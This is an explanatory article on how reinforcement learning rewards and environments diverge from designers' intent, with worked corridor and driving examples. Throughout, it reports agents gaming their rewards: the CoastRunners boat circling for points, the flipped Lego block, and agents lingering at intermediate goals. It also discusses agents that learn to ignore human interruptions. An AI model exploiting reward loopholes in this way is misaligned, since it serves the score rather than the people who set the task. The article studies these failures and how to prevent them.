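# Checking that a reinforcement learning agent's rewards and expectations match its designer's intent

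## What a designer intends and what the agent is given

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, which may be a game, a simulator or a real building. After each action it receives a number, called the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that bring higher totals. A designer chooses the rule that sets the reward and builds or picks the environment. These choices are all the agent receives from the designer, and they may not match what the designer intended.

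OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, in which the company trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Most players take the goal to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The designers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

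The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could steer the boat in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track. The agent still scored 20 percent more than human players on average, and more than it could have scored by completing the course in the normal way.

Accounts differ slightly on where the fault lay. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) attributes it to bad reward shaping. Shaping means adding reward to guide learning, separate from the reward for the outcome itself. On that reading, the points for targets were the added reward, and they made circling the best policy. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes the layout of the game. With the targets elsewhere, or with no lagoon, the boat would probably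 not have learned to circle. Points for targets guide a boat round a course reasonably well if the targets stay down once hit, but they reward circling if the targets come back and the boat has room to turn. A designer could not have found this problem by reading the scoring rule alone.

The problem persists, although the CoastRunners example is ten years old and its agent was tiny by current standards. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 cases of surprising behaviour from across machine learning, including some from systems built on large pretrained models. They argue that such models have not removed these failures and can make them worse.

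### The learning loop, in a corridor

A much smaller task is enough to define the terms. A delivery robot stands in a corridor. The dock where it should leave its parcel is 6 moves to the right, and an open stairwell is 1 move to the left.

| Square | −1 | 0 | 1 to 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is there | stairwell | robot's start | empty corridor | dock |
| Effect of entering | −5, episode ends | none | none | +10, episode ends |

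At each step the robot moves one square left, moves one square right, or waits. Every step carries a small penalty *c*, including the step that reaches the dock or the stairwell. If the robot has reached neither after 100 steps, the simulator cuts the attempt off. The designer prefers delivery to waiting, and waiting to falling, because someone can fetch a robot that is standing still.

An episode is one attempt, from the start to whatever ends it. At each step, the agent receives the state, a complete description of the situation, which here is the number of the square. (An agent with a camera would get only a partial view, called an observation.) The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and a rule called the reward function gives the agent a number, the reward. With *c* = 0.1, the step from square 5 into the dock gives 9.9, the step into the stairwell gives −5.1,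 and every other step gives −0.1.

An episode can end by termination or truncation. Termination is an ending that is part of the task, like arriving at the dock or falling down the stairs. Truncation is a cut-off imposed from outside the task, like the 100-step limit.

The sequence of states and actions in one attempt is a trajectory, and the sum of the rewards along it is the return. Walking straight to the dock takes six steps, so its return is 10 − 0.6 = 9.4. Designers often count later rewards for less. They pick a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, and multiply a reward's weight by it for each step of delay:

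$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9 the same walk returns about 5.4, mostly because the +10 arrives five steps after the first reward and so has a weight of 0.59. With γ = 0 only the next reward counts, so the dock adds nothing to the return for a robot at the start. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for discounting: it keeps the total finite in tasks that could run forever, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. He also points out that discounting amounts to assuming that the interaction will end at each step with probability 1 − γ, which is a one in ten chance when γ = 0.9.

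A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. "Always move right" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin at every square. The goal of training is to find a policy with a high expected return, which is the return averaged over any randomness in the policy and the environment.

Most methods also learn a value function, the agent's prediction of the return it will get from a given state. For "always move right", with *c* = 0.1 and no discounting, the correct predictions are 9.9 at square 5, 9.8 at square 4, and so on down to 9.4 at the start. The agent does not begin with these numbers. One common way of getting them, temporal-difference learning, adjusts the prediction after every step:

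$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Here *s* is the square the robot has just left, and *s′* is the one it has entered. The bracket is the gap between the old prediction for *s* and a slightly better-informed one, which is the reward just received plus the prediction for *s′*. The learning rate η sets how much of the gap to close. In the simplest version, the first delivery raises only the prediction for square 5, and the second also raises the prediction for square 4. Each further delivery extends the increase one square back along the corridor, so the robot has to reach the dock several times before the prediction for the starting square rises.

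### Five places where intent can be lost

In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) distinguish the ideal specification, which is what the designer intended, from the design specification, which is what the designer implemented. For a reinforcement learning agent, they count the environment, the reward function and the training algorithm as parts of the specification. Misspecification here means a reward or environment under which the best-scoring behaviour violates the designer's expectations.

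*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) represents the designer's real preferences as a function *r\** over outcomes. The agent optimises a proxy *r̂* that only approximates *r\**. The environment takes a policy and returns a probability for each outcome, so the same proxy can lead to good outcomes in one environment and terrible ones in another, as in the lagoon example.

Most of the literature concentrates on the reward. Krakovna and colleagues retell a case from 2017 in which a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to turn the red block upside down, which raises that face and is much easier than stacking. A reward can also go wrong because the designer rewards a means as if it were the end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy,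 2025) analyses this mistake. In the corridor, the numbers 10, 5 and *c* have to represent a ranking of three outcomes. Whether they do depends on their sizes, and a designer can check by writing trajectories by hand and comparing their returns.

People often copy the rules for time and endings, such as the discount factor, from earlier projects. Murphy treats the discount factor like the reward function: the designer chooses it, and it has to reflect the desired behaviour. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a guide for newcomers, notes that people frequently set up algorithms to optimise the undiscounted return while using a discount factor to estimate value functions. A designer who adds up the rewards on paper without discounting may then be checking a different quantity from the one the agent predicts.

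The agent is also given an environment, which may not work as the designer assumes. One simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues attribute this to wrong assumptions about the simulator's physics, and say that most such assumptions concern details the designer never considered. If the wheels in the corridor simulator never slip, the robot never experiences the danger of a wet floor beside a stairwell. Dharna and colleagues acknowledge that the line between a faulty reward and a faulty environment is fuzzy. The distinction still matters for choosing a repair, since the designer can either change the reward or fix the environment's bug and enforce the missing constraint.

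The agent's learning rule also affects whether its behavior matches the designer's intent, but it gets less attention, perhaps because it looks neutral. Kenton and colleagues give the example of an agent that people sometimes interrupt and override. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, estimate how good each action is in each state. Q-learning updates its estimate as if the agent will take the best available action next, while SARSA uses the action that actually comes next, including any override. Orseau and Armstrong showed in 2016 that Q-learning converges to a policy that ignores the interruptions and that SARSA does not. A designer who wants the agent to learn a policy that ignores interruptions would therefore get the wrong agent by choosing SARSA, even with the same reward and environment.

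Too little exploration can also keep an agent from learning the intended behavior, even when nothing is wrong with the reward. A robot that moves left or right at random from the start of the corridor reaches the stairwell before the dock six times out of seven. If it stops exploring before it has made enough deliveries, it may learn to avoid the stairs but never learn to deliver. On the other hand, Krakovna and colleagues observe that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss, so a reward that caused no problems with one agent can fail with a better one.

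Finally, training covers only some situations. Suppose the robot has a camera that shows where the dock is, and the dock is on the right in every training episode. "Go to the dock" and "go right" then earn identical returns, so training doesn't favor either. If the dock and the stairwell are later swapped, a robot that learned to go right walks down the stairs. Langosco et al. and Shah et al. demonstrated failures of this type in 2022 and named them goal misgeneralization.

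*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) addresses the problem by using an adversary to choose the training situations. The adversary keeps adapting them to maximise the agent's regret, which is roughly the gap between the best possible return and the one the agent gets. The "go right" robot would have high regret in a corridor with the dock on the left, so the adversary would tend to include that corridor. The paper reports that this method helps, but it cannot help with situations that the adversary cannot generate.

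A designer can check some of these places earlier than others. The reward, the time rules and the environment exist as code before training starts, so anyone can read them, calculate with them or step through them by hand. Reading can still miss problems, because a simulator can be too large for anyone to know all of it. The algorithm is also known in advance, but the result of a particular training run is not. A designer can list the situations that training leaves out, but the only way to learn how the agent behaves in them is to put the trained agent there, as scenario tests do.

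| Where intent can be lost | What a designer can inspect before training | What shows only afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The formula, and the returns it gives to chosen trajectories | Loopholes that the designer did not think to try |
| Time and endings | The discount factor, the step limit, the events that end an episode | How far they bent the learned policy |
| Environment | The rules and code of the simulator | Bugs and gaps that the agent's own search turns up |
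| Learning rule | The algorithm, its settings, its proven properties | What this particular run settled on |
| Situations absent from training | A list of what training leaves out | What the agent does there |

### Stating what the agent should do

This inspection requires something to compare the agent's behavior against. Judged by its CoastRunners score alone, the boat did better than a human player. It failed only against the designers' expectation that it would finish the race. They had not stated that expectation separately because they assumed the score would reflect it.

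Surprise at an agent's behavior can't replace a stated expectation, because good solutions can be surprising too. Krakovna and colleagues compare the upturned Lego block with "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move startled experts and turned out to be brilliant. Both were unexpected ways of scoring well, and the researchers place them on one spectrum, conceding that there is no objective way to tell the two kinds apart. Whether such a behavior is welcome depends on what the person wanted. The researchers note, for example, that an agent that finds a loophole is good news for someone who is only testing learning algorithms.

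Sometimes a designer can write the expectation as a second score. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) uses a miniature boat race, from a 2017 suite of safety tests, on a grid five squares wide. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward, and entering an arrow tile in the direction of its arrow adds 3. An agent can therefore gain 1 repeatedly by stepping backwards off a tile and then onto it again. The environment also keeps a score that the agent never receives, which rises with clockwise moves and falls with counter-clockwise ones, so shuffling back and forth adds nothing to it. Comparing the two scores reveals the fault immediately. This is seldom possible in real tasks, because a designer who could write the true score as code would normally use it as the reward.

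More often the designer states the expectation in a sentence, which leaves gaps. The corridor designer's ranking (deliver, then wait, then fall) orders three outcomes but doesn't specify how much risk of falling is acceptable, whereas the reward determines this. Suppose the floor is slippery and an attempt at delivery ends in the stairwell with probability *p*. Ignoring the small penalty for each step, the attempt has an expected return of 10(1 − *p*) − 5*p* and waiting returns 0, so the reward favours attempting delivery whenever *p* is below two thirds. A robot that falls down the stairs in six attempts out of ten is therefore doing what the reward favours, and the ranking doesn't rule it out either. That robot would fail a more specific test, such as "Deliver within 20 steps, fall in fewer than one episode in a thousand, and wait if the way to the dock is blocked."

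## How a designer's mistaken beliefs enter the reward

To turn even a precise expectation into a reward an agent can learn from, the designer has to imagine what the agent will do. If the designer is wrong about the environment, a reward that would work as imagined can fail in practice. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) bases its definition of misspecification on this mismatch between the designer's beliefs and reality, using two models of the same task. The designer's model contains what the designer believes about the agent's actions, where they lead and how heavily the agent discounts future rewards. The agent's model contains what is actually true. The designer picks a reward that would work in the designer's model, but the agent optimises it in the agent's model.

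### Expectations, sufficient rewards and misspecified rewards

In this framework, an expectation constrains how often the agent visits a set of states. It consists of the set, a comparison sign, and a number from 0 to 1. Later visits count for less, as later rewards do under a discount factor. For the delivery robot in the corridor, "never enter the stairwell" becomes ⟨{−1}, =, 0⟩ and "reach the dock" becomes ⟨{6}, >, 0⟩.

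Mechergui and Sreedharan assume only that a list could express what people expect, not that people carry such lists in their heads. They give two reasons why a designer writes a reward instead of the list. The list may be far longer than a few lines of reward code. It may also contain entries that the designer would never think to write down because they concern things the designer believes impossible, such as a robot jumping onto the table.

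A reward is *human-sufficient* if every policy that the designer thinks the agent might choose meets every expectation in the designer's model. A reasonable designer stops working on the reward at this point. A human-sufficient reward is *misspecified* if, in the agent's model, at least one optimal policy violates at least one expectation. For example, if ten policies tie for the highest return and one of them violates one expectation, the reward is misspecified. This strict standard seems right, since the designer doesn't control which of the tied policies training will find.

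### Two switches and no reward that fits both models

The following example shows why the definition doesn't mention a "true" reward. An agent can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. The designer wants the agent to end up safe but mistakes each switch for the other.

| Switch | Where the designer thinks it leads | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
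| A | safe state | unsafe state |
| B | unsafe state | safe state |

The agent acts once, so its return is R(A) if it presses A and R(B) if it presses B. The designer accepts a reward only if they expect an optimal agent to press A, which requires R(A) ≥ R(B). But this also makes pressing A optimal in the agent's model, where A leads to the unsafe state. So every reward that the designer would accept is misspecified. A reward that actually brings the agent to safety needs R(B) > R(A), and the designer would reject it as a mistake.

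The proof holds only if the reward depends on the switch pressed, which is how Mechergui and Sreedharan define rewards in their formal sections. If the reward can instead depend on the state the agent reaches, +1 for the safe state and −1 for the unsafe one works in both models. A designer who can reward an outcome directly should therefore do that, rather than reward the action they believe leads to it. This won't help with the table, because a designer who thinks the agent can't jump onto it has no reason to include a penalty for doing so, even though that penalty would be correct in both models.

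### Recovering the expectations by asking

Expectations carry over from one model to the other even when rewards don't. Mechergui and Sreedharan therefore give the agent a different task, which is to infer from the reward what the designer probably expected and ask about whatever remains unclear. Their algorithm handles two kinds of expectation: that the agent must never visit certain states, and that it must visit certain states at least sometimes. It assumes that the designer's model is known and that the designer expects optimal behaviour.

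Under those assumptions, if some optimal policy in the designer's model passes through a state, the designer can't have meant to forbid it, or the reward would not have been human-sufficient. The designer also can't have required a state that some optimal policy skips. The algorithm can therefore collect every state that no optimal policy visits as possibly forbidden, and every state that all optimal policies visit as possibly required. The first set contains all the states the designer meant to forbid, and the second contains all the states the designer meant to require.

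The expectations can't be inferred from the reward numbers. Designers put hints about how to do the task into the reward, so a high number may mark an intermediate step rather than the goal. They also leave out of the reward any states they think the agent will reach anyway or can never reach.

The algorithm finds the two sets with linear programs, which maximise a weighted sum under constraints that are themselves weighted sums. The unknowns are the discounted frequencies *x*(*s*, *a*) with which a policy takes action *a* in state *s*. They have to balance at every state:

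$$\sum_a x(s,a) = \delta(s,s_0) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} x(s',a')\,T(s',a',s)$$

The left side is the number of visits to *s*. On the right, δ adds 1 if *s* is the starting state, and the sum adds the discounted visits arriving from other states, where *T* is the probability of each move. The expected return is the sum of *x*(*s*, *a*) times the reward, so a standard solver can find the best policy.

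1. Solve the program in the designer's model to get the highest possible return.
2. Fix the return at that level, so that only optimal policies remain. For each state, maximise the visits to it. If the maximum is zero, the state is possibly forbidden.
3. With the return still fixed, require zero visits to each state in turn. If the program then has no solution, the state is possibly required.
4. Switch to the agent's model and look for a policy that avoids every possibly forbidden state and visits every possibly required one. Each of these demands may give way at a cost, and the program minimises the total cost.
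5. If the cost is zero, use that policy. Otherwise, ask the user about a state whose demand gave way: "Do I need to avoid this?" or "Do I need to visit this?" A yes makes the demand binding and a no deletes it. Then return to step 4.

Step 4 of the published program mistakenly sets the minimum for visits to a required state at zero, so the constraint is always satisfied. The intended minimum must be some small positive number, which anyone implementing the method has to choose.

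Suppose a warehouse robot has to reach a packing desk. The designer knows of a short route down an aisle and a longer one through the paint store, and rewards arrival at the desk, with discounting. In the designer's model the best policy takes the aisle, so the paint store is possibly forbidden, and the aisle and the desk are possibly required. But someone has walled off the aisle. No policy can meet all three demands, so the robot asks whether it has to visit the aisle. The designer says it doesn't, because the aisle was only on the way to the desk. The robot still can't reach the desk without entering the paint store. If the designer doesn't mind that, the robot goes through the store. If the designer does mind and also requires the desk, the program has no solution, and the robot can report that instead of picking a rule to break.

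The procedure always finishes when the number of states is finite, since at worst it asks about every state.

### The gridworld results and the baseline

Mechergui and Sreedharan compared their algorithm with a version of inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues introduced in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). Inverse reward design treats the reward a designer writes as evidence about the reward the designer meant. In the paper's main example, a designer expects a robot to encounter grass and dirt, and rewards it for reaching a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The robot then encounters lava. If it takes the reward literally, it drives straight through the lava, because the designer never gave lava a penalty.

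Inverse reward design assumes that the designer had a particular training environment in mind, and was likelier to write a given reward the better it would make the robot behave there:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big)$$

Here *w̃* is the list of weights the designer wrote, one for each type of terrain, and *w\** is the list the designer meant. The vector *φ̃* gives the average amount of each terrain the robot crosses when it follows the written weights in the training environment. The number β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Applying Bayes' rule to this formula gives a probability for each possible *w\**.

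Since the training environment has no lava, the lava entry of *φ̃* is zero whatever the designer writes, and the lava weight drops out of the formula. The written reward therefore gives the robot no information about lava. A robot that plans cautiously under that uncertainty goes around the lava, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in a small gridworld. The method also worked when two sensors' readings had matched during training but later differed. In that case, the robot headed for the target that both sensors identified.

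The method deals well with things the designer forgot. But it searches for a single reward that holds in both the imagined and the real environment, and no such reward exists in the two-switch example.

The 2024 comparison used five kinds of gridworld, with five random layouts at each size. In every case the designer's model was slightly wrong. These are the averages for the largest grids:

| Gridworld | What the designer has wrong | Size | Questions asked | Time (seconds) | Expectations violated by the baseline |
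|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | unaware of a moving walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.3 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | the obstacles | 11 × 11 | 11.8 | 135 | 6.0 |
| Four rooms | which doors the robot may use | 12 × 12 | 4.4 | 225 | 1.0 |
| Puddle | where the terrain types are | 11 × 11 | 2.4 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze | which paths are open | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 | 1.4 |

Answering about 12 questions for a grid of 121 squares is a modest burden. Minimax-regret querying, an earlier method that also relies on the user's answers, solved no problems within the 30-minute limit.

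The violation counts are much weaker evidence. Mechergui and Sreedharan removed the probability calculation from inverse reward design because it is slow, but that calculation is how the original method represents uncertainty. Their baseline instead put a positive reward on every possibly required state and a negative one on every possibly forbidden state, and then optimised. It also asked no questions, while the new algorithm received about a dozen correct answers. The new algorithm's count is zero by construction, because it only returns a policy that meets every remaining demand. The results omit how often it stopped without finding a policy.

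The user was also simulated. The program looked up each answer in the list of real expectations, so the user never misunderstood a question or changed their mind. "Visit at least sometimes" is also a weak requirement, since a robot that reaches its goal once in a thousand attempts satisfies it. The definition of an expectation allows a stricter number, but the algorithm doesn't use it.

The largest assumption is that the agent knows the designer's model, including any false beliefs. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this assumption. Its method starts with a set of models the user might have and finds each model's bottlenecks, the states that every route to the goal passes through. For example, a tourist who asks the way to a museum may expect to cross the river and see the city centre, and not mention either because both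 seem unavoidable. A guide who knows the metro would send the tourist that way, and the tourist would miss both. The agent therefore tries to plan a route through the bottlenecks of all the models, and asks the user only when it can't.

Bottlenecks depend on which moves are possible, not on how probable they are, so even an infinite set of models reduces to a finite number of cases. However, a wider set of models tends to produce more candidate states and so more possible questions. The method also covers only states that the user wants visited, so it would not reveal that a paint store is forbidden.

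### What designers get wrong in practice

Both algorithms assume that the designer reasons correctly from incorrect beliefs, but real designers also make mistakes when they have the facts. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, starting with a survey of 24 people who had designed a reward function in the past year. Twenty-two had refined their latest reward by trial and error. Eighteen had judged it by watching the trained agent, and only two by scoring example trajectories. Seven had caught an agent exploiting a loophole.

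They then gave 30 people an hour each to train an agent in a gridworld called Hungry Thirsty. The study calls the participants experts, though its criteria included having passed a class that covered reinforcement learning in depth. Seventeen were doctoral students and 7 were advanced undergraduates. Food is in one corner of the grid and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and thirst has a 10 percent chance of returning at each step. The aim is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible not hungry. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

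Sixteen of the 30 participants submitted a reward that failed to encode this task. Most of the failures depended on the layout. Twenty-five rewards worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 worked when they were in opposite corners.

One participant's reward gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry, 0.5 for being only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects about 0.5 per step. Eating adds 0.5 per step until thirst returns, which takes ten steps on average, so a meal gains roughly 5. The agent then walks back to the water hungry and thirsty, losing 0.55 per step compared with staying there. If the food and water are 3 steps apart, the shortest distance on the small grid, the walk loses 1.65 and eating is still better than staying. If they are 9 steps apart, the longest distance, the loss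 is 4.95, which cancels the gain, and the agent has only a 39 percent chance of reaching the food before it is thirsty again. At that distance, the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and never eat.

The participant ranked the four states sensibly. The mistake was to treat the reward as a score for how good each state is, when the agent adds up rewards over time. Booth and colleagues found that 83 percent of participants reasoned by weighing how good each state was, while only 30 percent mentioned rewards accumulating.

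The study also measured overfitting, in which a designer tunes a reward to one learning algorithm or its settings. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 (68 percent) had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. One of them discarded a reward that scored about 138,000 with an algorithm called DDQN and submitted one that scored about 1,000 with the same algorithm.

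A larger computer experiment had a similar result. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards for Hungry Thirsty and ranked the rewards by how much the agents ate. The ranking with a discount factor of 0.99 was almost unrelated to the ranking with 0.8 (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings). A designer who chooses a reward by trial and error is therefore also relying on a belief about the learner, which may become false when someone changes a setting.

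These results come from one gridworld, and an hour is a short time, but they show a gap in the query algorithm's guarantee. Suppose the designer's model is correct and the reward is the one that keeps the agent at the water. The optimal policy never eats, so the algorithm lists every well-fed state as possibly forbidden. Staying at the water meets all the algorithm's requirements with no penalty, so it makes no queries and returns a policy that starves the agent. In general, the algorithm makes no queries when the two models agree, so it can't detect a designer's miscalculation. An appendix to *Expectation Alignment* extends the method to designers who reason imperfectly, which enlarges both sets of candidate states, but the experiments don't test the extension.

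People may make more mistakes when they name a goal than when they assign numerical rewards. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) compared the two in *Goals vs. Rewards*, with participants who were mostly not trained in AI. Fifteen of them watched videos of three simple tasks, such as a robot moving a suitcase, and specified each task both ways. They got 47 percent of the rewards right and 18 percent of the goals.

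The usual mistake with goals was to include a fact that was true partway through but not at the end. For example, participants listed "the robot is holding the suitcase" as a goal, although the robot had put it down by the end. In a follow-up with five people, the videos showed which facts stopped being true, and the gap between goals and rewards closed, with 73 percent of goals and 67 percent of rewards correct. In a further version with 15 people, 67 percent of both were correct. Participants still preferred goals by a wide margin, and writing a reward took them about 80 percent longer than writing a goal.

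The 47 percent isn't comparable to the share of working rewards in Hungry Thirsty, though the two figures are equal. The suitcase tasks were small and had no randomness, and the agent couldn't get stuck in a loop, so nobody could make the mistake the experts made. Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They also counted a reward as correct if the intended behaviour was one of several that tied for best (9 percent of the rewards), and some of those rewards could fail the stricter definition in *Expectation Alignment*.

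### Means rewarded as ends

When participants listed the held suitcase as a goal, they mistook a step toward what they wanted for the goal itself. Marklund and colleagues show how much damage this mistake can do in a reward, even when the designer is right that the step is useful. Their example has three states and two actions, "stay" and "move". The agent starts in a common state, where "move" succeeds only with a small probability ε. If it succeeds, the agent reaches an instrumental goal, where each step gives a reward of −1. From there, "move" leads to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward *M* and returns the agent to the common state.

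Take *M* = 100 and ε = 1/98. An agent that always moves spends an average of 98 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It earns 100 − 1 = 99 in 100 steps, or 0.99 per step, the best possible. An agent that stops at the instrumental goal earns −1 per step, the worst possible.

Now suppose the designer wants to encourage progress and gives the instrumental goal a reward of 5 instead of −1, which is a twentieth of the reward for the terminal goal. A full cycle yields 105 in 100 steps, or 1.05 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal yields 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever, and no policy is worse by the designer's real standard.

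Marklund and colleagues make "slight" precise by mixing the true reward with the value function, which says how good the future looks from each state:

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

With the numbers above and the common state's value set to 0, the instrumental goal has a value of about 97, close to the terminal goal's 99. A β of just over 2 percent is enough to make it optimal to stay at the instrumental goal. At 3 percent, the instrumental goal has a mixed reward of 1.9, while a full cycle averages 1.0. By the general theorem, for any fixed amount of mixing, however small, the worst policy becomes optimal once *M* is large enough and ε is small enough.

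A reward that an algorithm learns from human choices can contain the same error, even if nobody writes it down. In a common method, people compare short pieces of behaviour, and the algorithm assumes that they prefer the piece with more reward. But people also look ahead and prefer pieces that end in a promising state. Marklund and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons of single steps by such people, the method learns the value function (plus a constant) and treats it as the reward. The mistaken belief in this case is the algorithm's assumption about how people choose. In the three-state example, an agent trained on that reward again stops at the instrumental goal.

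Ibarz and colleagues had already seen something similar in 2018, when they trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward rose as the agent climbed, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

An environment is prone to this failure when the agent can rarely return to the states that are actually rewarding but can linger in promising states that give little or negative reward. A designer can check for both features before training. The ladder example has both, since the game ends once the player completes the level but the agent can stand on the top rung indefinitely. So does Marklund and colleagues' example of a hypothetical AI therapist that earns reward each time a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. A cured patient stops coming, so the therapist earns the most reward by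 never moving on to longer periods.

The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect that real learned rewards will seldom be an exact mixture of reward and value. How often the problem arises in larger systems is an open empirical question.

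## Comparing returns on trajectories written by hand

A designer can find some of these mistakes before any training by writing down a few trajectories, adding up the rewards along each, and checking whether the totals rank the trajectories as the designer would. This takes minutes, but few of the designers Booth and colleagues surveyed had done it. In the 2024 lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox calls the search for such mismatches "the most powerful method I'm aware of."

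1. Write a handful of trajectories that differ in ways the designer cares about. Include the intended behaviour, a bad failure, and doing nothing.
2. Rank them from best to worst without looking at the reward.
3. Compute the return of each one, including step penalties and any reward at the end.
4. Compare every pair. If the return puts a pair the other way round, the reward has a fault.

A designer can describe a trajectory without listing every action. Most rewards depend on a few summary values, such as the number of steps, the distance covered and whether anything crashed, and the designer can fill those in even when the task is far too large to simulate by hand.

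The delivery robot's designer ranks delivering first, waiting second and falling last. The table gives the undiscounted returns for three values of the step penalty *c*.

| Trajectory | Designer's rank | *c* = 1 | *c* = 0.1 | *c* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the dock (6 steps) | 1 | 4 | 9.4 | 9.94 |
| Wait until the cut-off (100 steps) | 2 | −100 | −10 | −1 |
| Step into the stairwell (1 step) | 3 | −6 | −5.1 | −5.01 |

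With a penalty of 1 per step, falling beats waiting by 94 points. Falling also beats waiting at 0.1, the penalty used in the earlier examples. The trajectories are in the right order only when the penalty, *c*, is below about 0.05. The designer added the penalty to encourage speed, but it subtracts the most from the longest trajectory, in which the robot stands still and harms nothing.

Walking to the dock has the highest return in every column, so a robot that learns the task perfectly would not reveal the problem until someone blocks the corridor. The best remaining option under *c* = 0.1 is then the stairs. Discounting can also hide the problem. With γ = 0.9, waiting at *c* = 0.1 returns about −1, which ranks it above the stairs, as intended. The designer therefore has to calculate the returns with the discount factor that defines the task.

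### How much risk the reward accepts

As the slippery floor showed, a reward can rank the outcomes correctly and still accept too much risk. To measure how much, the designer compares a safe trajectory with a gamble between a good one and a bad one. Call the bad trajectory *A*, the safe one *B* and the good one *C*. *B* should be something the agent can achieve with certainty, usually by doing nothing. The indifference point is the probability of success *p* at which the gamble and the safe option have the same expected return:

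$$G(B) = p\,G(C) + (1-p)\,G(A) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{G(B)-G(A)}{G(C)-G(A)}$$

In the corridor with *c* = 0.01, this gives (−1 + 5.01) / (9.94 + 5.01), or about 0.27. The reward favours attempting delivery as soon as success is more likely than 27 percent. (The slippery-floor example gave one third because it ignored the step penalty.)

The designer can also choose an acceptable risk and use the formula to solve for the fall penalty. For the reward to favour waiting unless success is at least 99 percent likely, the penalty has to be about 1,084, more than 200 times the original. The stricter expectation from earlier, fewer than one fall in a thousand episodes, requires a penalty of about 10,930. Few people would choose penalties this large by judging how bad a fall feels compared with a delivery worth 10.

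Some algorithms clip each reward to a fixed range, which can shrink large penalties. Knox warns about this, using the example of a reward that gives −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for reaching the goal. Suppose the corridor's training code clips every reward to between −1 and 1. The fall penalty of 1,084 becomes 1, and so does the reward for delivery. Falling then returns −1, and waiting returns 100 × −0.01, which is also −1. The indifference point drops from 99 percent to zero, so any chance of delivery justifies the attempt. The designer should therefore calculate returns from the rewards the learning algorithm receives, after any clipping.

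### Nine published driving rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, applied both tests to research on self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 papers and examined 10 of them closely, writing to the papers' authors for missing details. The results describe research from 2017 to 2020, when those ten papers appeared. They could make the comparison for nine of the ten rewards, but not for the tenth, because a collision appeared to be impossible in that paper's task.

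They estimated the return of three trajectories under each reward: a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination, a car that stays parked, and a drive that reaches the destination. They assumed that anyone with a stake would prefer a parked car to a certain crash.

One of the rewards came from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gives 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 2 if the car ends up entirely in the other lane, and 0.00002 if the collision damage is total, so one metre of progress offsets the damage penalty for 50,000 such collisions. On a one-kilometre route, a car that reaches 60 km/h and crashes at the halfway point gets 500 for progress and 3 for speed, and loses 2 for leaving its lane. Its return is 501, while a car that stays parked gets 0.

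| Source of the reward | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA simulator (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout driving (2019) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Hierarchical motion planning (2020) | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Occluded intersections (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. All nine gave the highest return to arriving, so a car that could always arrive would gain nothing by crashing. But under those seven rewards, a car that can't yet drive safely would get a higher return by setting off towards a certain collision than by staying parked.

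The intersections reward was one of the two that passed. Its indifference point is (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1), or 0.83, so it favours driving whenever the car gets across more than five times out of six. To compare this with human drivers, Knox and colleagues converted it into a distance per collision:

$$\text{km per collision} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) \times \text{route length in km}$$

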